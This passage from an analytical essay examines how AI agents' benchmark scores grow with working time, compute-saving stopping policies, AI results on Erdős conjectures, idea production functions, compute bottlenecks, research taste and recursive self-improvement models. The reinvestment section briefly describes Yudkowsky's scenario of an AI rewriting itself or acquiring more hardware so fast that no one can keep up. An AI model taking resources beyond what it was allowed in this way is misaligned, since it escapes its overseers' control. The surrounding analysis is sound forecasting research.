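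A better start matters more when κ is low. If two models have the same κ but one starts with twice the odds, the weaker one needs 2^(1/κ) times as long to reach the same score. This is twice as long for κ = 1 and 16 times as long for κ = 0.25. The multiple is the same at every score, so capability acts as a rate. If κ also differs between the models, the multiple changes with the target score, much as it changed with game length for the two versions of Stockfish.

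As long as κ is positive, the score predicted by the formula keeps rising toward 100%, but it can rise extremely slowly. The agent with κ = 1 reaches 60% after 7 hours of work, including the first two, whereas the agent with κ = 0.25 needs about 300 hours. EdgeBench's runs last only 12 hours, which is too short to distinguish such slow progress from a true ceiling.

### How well the law predicts later scores

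Zheng and colleagues fitted the formula to scores at early checkpoints and used it to predict later scores. On AutoLab, they used the first 60% of the budget to predict scores at 80% and 100%. On EdgeBench, they used the first eight hours to predict scores at 10 and 12 hours. The formula accounted for an average of 84.4% of the variation in later scores within a category (R² = 0.844), with a typical error of 2.31 points.

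Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on measuring capability. Later scores were close to earlier ones, so repeating the last early score gave an error of 3.10 points. Fitting a separate logistic curve to each model, with no information from other benchmarks, reduced the error to 2.52. In the system optimisation and software engineering categories, repeating that last early score was more accurate than using the full formula.

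The choice of five components also used some information from the later scores. Choosing the number from early data alone gave 19 components and raised the error to 2.49, hardly better than separate curves. With only four or five models in a category, five components can fit almost any difference between them, so the fit selected depends on a statistical penalty on large weights. The logistic shape has somewhat better support. Across all 29 benchmarks, it predicted later scores better than a straight line in log time in eight of the ten categories, with an average error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the line.

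All these predictions are for models whose early scores on the same tasks were already known, so they don't test whether the formula can predict a new model's return to time from its benchmark results alone.

### Rising averages and fewer improvements

Average scores kept rising, but a shrinking share of models improved. On a typical task, 83% of the models improved during the first interval between checkpoints and 48% during the last, a fall of 35.2 percentage points (95% interval 29.5 to 40.8). The share fell in every category, by 20 points in formal mathematics and 54 in system optimisation.

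Part of this fall could come from using best-so-far scores, which rise only when an agent beats its own record. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts of equal average quality at a steady rate. Its best attempt in the first four hours is equally likely to come in either half, so it has a 50% chance of improving between hours two and four. By the same reasoning, its chance of improving between hours 10 and 12 is about 17%. On AutoLab's schedule, the chance would fall from 50% to 20%.

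Many of the curves also average several runs, and one improving run is enough to raise an average. If we assume that every curve averages three runs, the chances in this example would fall from 88% to between 42% and 49%, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues observed. Agents that kept trying, without running out of ideas or learning from their mistakes, could therefore produce a similar fall.

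Best-so-far scores also hide any damage from continuing, since a worse later answer never replaces a better earlier one. An agent that has to choose its own final answer may submit the worse one. *UltraHorizon* (2025) reports tests of GLM-4.5 on exploration tasks with limits of 25 to 150 steps. In one environment, its average score rose to 7.30 at 125 steps and then fell to 6.56 at 150. In another, it did best with 25 steps. GLM-4.5 is now old, but any agent whose work can get worse as it continues would benefit from a good checker and a saved copy of its best answer.

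Zheng and colleagues also found that models' benchmark results had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with their final scores and 0.19 with how often they were still improving near the end. A model may improve less often at the end because it has already made most of its gains. In system optimisation, three models had made at least 91% of their observed gains after using 60% of the budget, compared with 71.5% for GLM 5.2. Each correlation is based on only four or five models, so one unusual model can change it considerably.

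### When to stop a run

The same forecasts can help someone use the value of computation, described earlier, to decide whether to let an agent continue. At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues' policy predicts how much the score will rise in the next interval and by the end of the budget. It starts from the growth expected for that model and category, then adjusts for the run's score, its recent gains and how long it has gone without improving. It limits the predicted gain to the difference between the run's score and a perfect score.

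The policy predicts the gain from the next interval and the gain from the rest of the budget, then subtracts a penalty for computing time from each. If either result is positive, the agent runs for one more interval and the policy repeats the calculation. Suppose the penalty for a full run is 10 points and the agent has used 40% of its time. The next 20% of the budget carries a penalty of 2 points and should add only 1, so it isn't worthwhile on its own. But if the remaining 60% carries a penalty of 6 points and should add 8, the agent continues. Looking ahead to the end of the budget prevents some of the early stopping that a one-step rule would cause when gains come late.

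Zheng and colleagues tested the policy by replaying completed runs and stopping them where it would have stopped. They used other models' runs to set how heavily the policy weighed time against score. On AutoLab, the policy saved 32.8% of the time and lost 1.52 points, or 2.4% of the full-run score. On EdgeBench, it saved 30.9% and lost 1.19 points, or 3.3%. They also compared the policy with a simple cut-off at a fixed time. When both methods saved half the time on AutoLab, the policy kept 90.5% of the full score and the fixed cut-off kept 77.1%. On EdgeBench the gap was smaller, at 91.8% to 89.5%, perhaps because its published curves average over runs and so don't show when a particular agent got stuck.

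The test excluded each model's own past runs but used other models' runs on the same tasks. Someone with a new kind of task would have less relevant data. The research team has withheld the individual AutoLab runs for now, so others cannot yet reproduce those savings.

### Fixed budgets and further attempts in mathematics

Open research problems offer far more room for improvement than tasks with known solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures, all unresolved as of August 2026, from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

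A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. One solution took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. Running the whole set at this budget costs roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The researchers initially calculated Astra's spending at another model's prices, which were about half its own, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money produced one more solution, which cost $405, but the researchers left it out of the official score. This gives a rough idea of the return to a larger budget, but Astra planned its work around a display that showed the wrong amount remaining.

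The team also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
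| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The computation for these results cost more than $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as a fixed-budget run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. That suggests strongly diminishing returns, but the comparison is imprecise because some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again, and the attempts differed in both length and number. Astra solved two of the new problems in only one attempt out of three, so luck also affected which problems it solved.

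Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. A few failures are weak evidence that a particular problem is out of reach. If Astra had a one-in-three chance on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time. But 172 straight failures would be almost impossible if it had that chance on all 56 problems, so its success rate on most of these problems must have been much lower at these budgets. Some attempts may also have failed because Astra found an argument but couldn't formalise it in Lean.

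The results are also hard to place on a scale of human time. Erdős's first problem dates from 1931, and Astra disproved the conjecture in 27 hours on one attempt and 84 on another. Nobody has a time for a successful human attempt to enter in METR's formula, and the decades the problem stayed open don't measure how long one expert would have needed.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI produced them with a different, unreleased model, so they don't show whether Astra could have solved the same problems with more time.

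## Faster researchers, more researchers and the wait for experiments

Unlike a single problem, a research field has many people working on it at once and building on each other's results. It can get more thinking done with faster researchers or with more of them. The two can have very different returns, and factors other than thinking, such as how long an experiment takes, may limit both.

### Speed against numbers

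Yudkowsky argues that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet his impression is that no more changed between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, though he admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. He also points to Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research and could, with difficulty, have doubled its research staff. Intel would have had a strong reason to do this if it would have produced new chips twice as fast. The fact that it didn't suggests that the most valuable discoveries had to wait for earlier ones, although Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, noted that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

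Computers can run much longer sequences of dependent steps than brains can. Neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in one second involves at most about 100 steps in a row. A processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. Yudkowsky compares this with a conversation that began 150,000 years ago, with one statement every five seconds, which would have reached only about 10¹² statements. A statement takes far more thought than a processor step, so we can't use the comparison to work out how fast a machine would think.

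Yudkowsky uses the chess game between Kasparov and the World Team as an example of how badly people combine their efforts. The team's 5,000 voters lost, even though by his rough count they had several thousand times as many connections between neurons as Kasparov. Most of them weren't skilled enough to contribute, and they couldn't copy the skill of their best player. They also had to explain their analysis in words, whereas AI systems might copy skills and half-finished analyses directly. But Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, so the game is weak evidence about how much adding people helps.

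Yudkowsky considers several reasons why adding scientists might help so little. Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields grow, or each discovery may have to wait for the one before it. AI researchers would face both obstacles. Or human institutions may limit progress, because old scientists defend old theories until they retire, organisations have room for only a few leading figures, and funders can't tell who is productive. Yudkowsky finds the institutional explanations most plausible and expects a single AI running on more hardware to avoid many of these problems, though he notes that the sociology of science isn't his field.

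### Slow hardware and slow instruments

Yudkowsky also answers two objections to the idea that AI would think fast enough to transform research. The first is that an early advanced AI might need a large fraction of the world's computing power, which would make it slow and hard to speed up. He replies that such a system would still be fast at some kinds of thought, such as arithmetic. He adds that if it needed so much hardware because its algorithms were poor, it would have more to gain from better ones. He remains uncertain about this case.

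The second objection is that fast thinking is useless without fast instruments. Astronomers depend on expensive telescopes and particle physicists on accelerators, so doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts might only make them more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. The objection applies less to mathematicians, who are limited mainly by their own thinking.

Yudkowsky argues that most fields resemble mathematics more than astronomy in this respect, because most laboratories close at night. An observatory would never leave a good telescope idle so that its staff could sleep. A laboratory that leaves its equipment idle overnight must have more equipment time than its researchers can use, so researchers who never slept would speed it up. However, some experiments, such as growing cells in an incubator, continue after everyone has gone home. And a laboratory that uses its equipment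 for eight hours a day can at most triple that use. The argument is therefore stronger for researchers who think twice as fast than for those who think a hundred times as fast.

Yudkowsky replies that people would then invest in faster instruments, which have had little value so far because human brains were the slowest part of the process. He concedes that building instruments still takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. But some problems may need no new experiments, and he suggests that if pure thought could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow soon. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on structures that laboratories had already measured, was predicting many structures accurately. That supports his view that existing data can replace some experiments, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed.

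### The idea production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, whose later work on combining ideas appeared earlier, proposed an equation that relates technical progress to research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes it as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function.

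The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

Suppose instead that the same researchers think four times as fast and nothing else holds them up. They now do four years' work in one, so progress is four times as fast whatever λ is. If s is thinking speed relative to today, the right-hand side becomes δ·s·L^λ·A^(1−β). A company with enough computing power to run either 1,000 AI researchers at human speed or 100 at ten times human speed should choose the second option. With λ = 0.5, the smaller, faster team makes progress about 3.2 times as quickly.

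The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers stays the same. For growth to stay at a steady rate g, the number of researchers must grow at a rate n that satisfies

λ·n = β·g.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology grows 2% a year if the number of researchers grows 4% a year. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes the general point that increasing difficulty alone doesn't stop growth. Even with a fixed number of researchers, A eventually rises in proportion to t^(1/β). Doubling the time then multiplies A by about 2^(1/β), so a field as a whole has logarithmic returns to time if we measure progress by the logarithm of A.

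### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth steady. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and other evidence, and describes the same rise in research effort across varied fields.

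The 18-fold increase occurred while the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of about 1.16 million. With λ = 1, β is therefore ln 18/ln 1,160,000, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed for the next one by only about 15%. For the economy as a whole, research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3% a year. If technology improved by, say, 2% a year, β would be about 2.7, and each doubling of technology would make the next require more than six times as many researchers.

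Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the finding depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, because life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that this choice almost guarantees the result, because if an idea is defined so that the historical trend represents a constant flow of ideas, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers grows.

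This is a strong objection to comparing "ideas" across fields, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience. The objection is weaker against the equation. With β = 0.2, progress per researcher is proportional to A^0.8 when we count transistors and to A^(−0.2) when we measure percentage growth, so the same equation gives both the 64,000-fold rise and the 18-fold fall. But β depends on the unit. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, β is twice as large for usefulness as for transistors. We therefore can't apply a value of β from chip-making to AI without first deciding how to measure AI progress.

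Guzey and colleagues also question whether case studies can show that ideas are getting harder to find in general, since new fields may open as old ones run out. Bloom and colleagues address this by looking at total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't account for. Guzey and colleagues consider total factor productivity a very poor measure of innovation.

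It is also hard to separate duplication from increasing difficulty. The chip data fit λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 equally well. When technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β. We therefore can't tell from Yudkowsky's observation of more scientists and steady progress whether problems became harder or scientists duplicated one another's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, warns that poor data and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the results highly uncertain.

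### Why λ may fall as teams grow

The equation treats λ as a constant, but a simple example shows why it might not be. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of working and takes a year to test, and that a laboratory tests n of them at once until one works:

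| Approaches tested at once | Expected time (years) | Expected number of tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 23 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 41 | 9.9 |

Going from 1 team to 10 speeds up the project as much as λ = 0.81 would. Between 10 and 20 teams, the equivalent λ is 0.43, and between 20 and 40 it is 0.17. The project always takes at least a year, so no number of teams can speed it up more than tenfold. An estimate of λ from small laboratories would greatly overstate what the thirtieth team adds.

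*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes this argument about research as a whole. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each improvement before building on it. The standard equation implies that enough engineers could. Trammell proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. He thinks the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change if millions of AI systems became available.

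AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

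To measure these effects, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Because every group would start with the same technology, any difference in progress would reflect the size of the group and not ideas getting harder to find. The experiment could also show the group size at which extra agents begin to repeat work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

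### Waiting for results

Faster thinking avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't shorten experiments. Suppose researchers spend a share f of a project waiting for experiments and the rest thinking. If they think s times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which describes programs that can speed up only some of their steps.

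| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 2× as fast | Thinking 10× as fast | Thinking 100× as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A field like mathematics would belong in the top row and one like astronomy near the bottom. In the 30% row, thinking ten times as fast makes the project only 2.7 times as fast, and the project can't go more than 3.3 times as fast however much thinking speeds up.

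The formula also makes Yudkowsky's point about investment more precise. With f = 30% and researchers at today's speed, halving the length of every experiment makes the project 18% faster. If researchers think ten times as fast, waiting takes up 81% of the project's time, and halving the experiments makes it 68% faster. Faster thinkers therefore have much more reason to pay for faster instruments, though they still have to wait for someone to build them.

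The formula assumes that nobody thinks while an experiment runs, although in practice a researcher can work on another project in the meantime. That keeps the researcher busy, but it doesn't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last result. The formula also assumes that faster researchers need the same experiments in the same order. They might instead run more of them side by side, if they have the equipment.

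### Labour and computing power

In AI research, the equipment is mostly computing power. Economists often describe how it combines with research labour using a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing. F replaces L in Jones's equation. The elasticity σ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will raise its computing per researcher by σ%. At σ = 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ·L^(1−γ).

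The table shows how much F rises when labour increases and computing stays fixed, starting from K = L = 1 with γ = 0.5:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | about 320,000 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 32 | none | none |

At σ = 0.5, this is the waiting formula with f = 50%. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits what extra labour can achieve, but the limit may be high. At σ = 0.83, the limit is 32 times the starting level, and a million times as much labour reaches 24 times that level.

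Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's concern that, if experiments and insight are complements, progress from better software alone can speed up only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, but noted that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy.

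Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far computing per researcher rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes.

In their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because the price of a single operation fell relative to wages,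 while the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

Both estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of how much computing each company used for research. They relied on a report that OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company and year. The regression can then show only how staff numbers varied with prices among companies with similar training budgets. The first estimate also has a problem, because if computing power were the right input, taking account of model size should not have changed the result. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is correct.

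Even a middle value of σ would reduce the return to labour a good deal. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the case σ = 1 with an exponent of about two-thirds on computing, according to an automated summary posted with it. Labour then has an exponent of about one-third, so ten times as much labour gives only about 2.2 times as much effective research. The post proposes tests that would be more informative than company accounts, including randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams.

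*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes data and computing power for training, as well as computing for experiments, among the possible shortages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements but leaves experimental computing out of its model, and states that its results therefore don't cover cases where a shortage of computing holds back progress.

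### Research taste

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. AI researchers often call this ability research taste. It includes choosing a direction, deciding which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the waiting formula, suppose better taste reduces the number of experiments by a factor of k. The speed-up becomes

1/(f/k + (1 − f)/s).

With f = 30%, s = 10 and k = 3, the project runs 5.9 times as fast, compared with 2.7 times from faster thinking alone. In this model, better judgement also raises the upper limit on the speedup from 3.3 to 10, which faster thinking alone cannot do.

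Taste also matters to the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. They note that careful design and small trial runs can replace some large experiments. If a researcher can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same computing power provides a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability doesn't improve. An AI that steadily got better at such predictions could escape a bottleneck that looks absolute in their second estimate.

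### Taste in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives research taste a central place in a forecast of AI progress. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput to get research effort, which drives software progress through a version of Jones's equation.

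The model has separate milestones for coding and research taste. The first, an "Automated Coder", could replace a company's entire coding staff. The next, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", matches the taste of the best human researcher. After the first milestone, improvements in coding matter less and less because the supply of computing for experiments becomes the main constraint.

The earlier table can illustrate this, although its numbers don't come from the model. If σ = 0.83 and F stands for experiment throughput, a company with 10,000 times its original coding labour has about 15 times its original throughput. Doubling that labour adds only 9% to throughput, whereas doubling taste doubles research effort.

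The forecast then depends on how quickly AI taste improves. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. It assumes that taste rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which counts better software as extra training computation. The value of each experiment rises exponentially with taste, and therefore as a power of effective compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one standard deviation, and each standard deviation doubles the value of an experiment, a thousandfold increase makes experiments eight times as valuable.

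AI's research taste has little effect at first because, in the model, AI replaces the weakest human researchers before the strongest. Once AI does all the research and improves its own successors, some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until more computing power is available. The fastest cases usually require taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find.

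The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour but too little computing power could shift to research that needs fewer large experiments. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder at 30%, compared with the model's 26%.

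METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for being too sensitive to its assumption about how much harder each doubling of the coding time horizon is than the last. Changing that assumption could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative doesn't separate taste from software engineering. It has fewer numbers to guess, but it can't represent a company whose AI writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments.

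## When AI research improves the AI that does it

In the idea production function, researchers are an outside input. Their discoveries raise the level of technology, but technology doesn't supply more researchers or better ones. AI research could be different because the systems it produces can do research too. Yudkowsky calls this loop cognitive reinvestment.

### Three cases for reinvestment

Yudkowsky explains the loop by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron in the reactor could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

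For AI, k describes how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose the first round of research adds 10 points to an AI's capability, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. With k = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never total more than 20. With k = 0.9, the limit is 100. With k = 1, the AI gains 10 points in every round, and with k above 1, each round adds more than the last.

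Yudkowsky describes a future for each case. With k well below 1, millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and AI isn't worth its cost. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy gradually and no single system matters much. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. With k well above 1, one AI improves itself so fast that no one else can keep up.

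A reactor with k only slightly above 1 can grow slowly or very fast, depending on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor had k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced k = 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both reactions need about 1,155 rounds to double, but the average round takes a tenth of a second with the late neutrons and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them. Yudkowsky's third case therefore requires short rounds as well as a large k. His example is an AI that rewrites its own software or gets hold of more existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

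### The fizzle argument and the evolution argument

The argument for a fizzle assumes logarithmic returns. If w units of cognitive work improve an AI by log(w), reinvesting that gain produces the sequence log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))) and so on. For w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the first three terms are 6.9078, 6.9146 and 6.9146. The first reinvestment adds 0.1%, and the second adds too little to show at four decimal places.

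This calculation assumes that each round starts again with the same 1,000 units of work and that one point of improvement supplies only one extra unit. If instead the AI works continuously, and its speed equals its score, which is the logarithm of all the work done so far, the score keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The first 1,000 units of work bring the score to 6.9, and doubling it to 13.8 takes a million units in total. Going from 6.9 to 13.8 takes about 78,000 units of time, compared with 145,000 if the AI's speed had stayed at 6.9, so reinvestment nearly halves the time needed.

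The result changes if each point of score multiplies research speed by e (about 2.72) instead of adding to it. Speed is then proportional to the work done so far, which gives exponential growth. Logarithmic returns therefore imply a fizzle only if an extra point adds little to the speed of the next round of research.

The opposing argument comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky points out that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large cognitive gains did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. Humans also developed everything from agriculture to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI that could make such changes to itself should therefore grow faster than human civilisation did.

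Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The three kinds of fossil do not mark equal steps in cognitive performance. The comparison also concerns how easily evolution, a blind process, found better brains up to the human level, and AI research may face quite different obstacles beyond that level.

### Effort and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the effort that goes into improving a system from the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, restates the model. Leaving out a constant, it is

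dI/dt = O/R(I),

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort applied to improving it, and R is the recalcitrance, or the work needed to add one more unit of intelligence. At first people supply the effort. If the system eventually does nearly all the work on itself, and we measure intelligence and effort in the same units, O is approximately I.

If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence, I, which therefore grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Yudkowsky's fizzle requires recalcitrance to rise much faster. With logarithmic returns to cumulative work, recalcitrance grows exponentially with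 I.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, a fixed team with a fixed budget would double the system's capability at regular intervals, and this would be recognisable before the system takes over its own improvement. Bostrom suggests Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a possible example, but acknowledges that the resources behind it kept growing. Hoffman adds that in many industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve, so growing effort could explain those trends too.

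### Solving the power-law equation

All of Bostrom's cases fit the equation

dA/dt = c·A^p,

where A is the system's capability, c is a constant and p sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. For p other than 1, dividing by A^p and integrating from a starting level of A = 1 gives

A = [1 + (1 − p)·c·t]^(1/(1−p)).

With c = 1, this becomes (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5 and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5. For p = 1, the solution is e^t.

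| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | no value |

All three start at the same rate. With p = 1.5, A passes every finite level before t = 2, which mathematicians call a singularity. For any p above 1, the singularity comes at t = 1/((p − 1)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that probably nobody in the field thinks capability would really become infinite. The equation might still describe growth well over many orders of magnitude before some limit stops it.

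With p = 0.5, returns to capability diminish, since doubling A raises the rate of progress by only 41%. But A grows by increasing amounts, gaining 1.25 in the first unit of time and 1.75 in the second. So an AI can improve by more each year even when returns are diminishing and its percentage growth rate is falling towards zero.

### AI labour in the idea production function

The last section's equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), can supply a value for p. Suppose AI systems already do research as well as people, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. With computing power C, the research labour force is L = C·A. Substituting this gives

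dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β),

so p = 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, p is 1.2, and each tenfold increase in efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by about 1.6. If β is 0.6 instead, p is 0.9, and each tenfold increase cuts the growth rate by about a fifth.

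The substitution assumes that a more efficient AI means more copies. If efficiency instead makes the same researchers think faster, there is no crowding penalty. The exponent p then becomes 2 − β, and growth accelerates whenever β is below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, p is 0.7 if efficiency adds copies and 1.2 if it adds speed. Whether the extra thinking is serial or parallel could therefore determine whether growth accelerates, although researchers waiting for experiments would gain much less from speed.

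Published estimates can be confusing because r has two meanings. Economists often use it for the ratio λ/β and state the condition as r > 1, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values generally differ elsewhere. In the example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 1.67 and the exponent is 1.2.

### Estimates of λ/β for software

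*Estimating Idea Production* and a 2025 study by Eth and Davidson both looked at past progress in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both found that software progress would not keep accelerating without a further feedback loop, such as AI doing the research. In the notation used here, this means β was positive.

To estimate the ratio, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This follows from the steady-growth condition λ·n = β·g. They take both to have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the threshold. But they also list several other estimates of algorithmic progress. If research effort tripled annually, these would imply:

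| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Initial training, models at the frontier | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3× | 1.0 |
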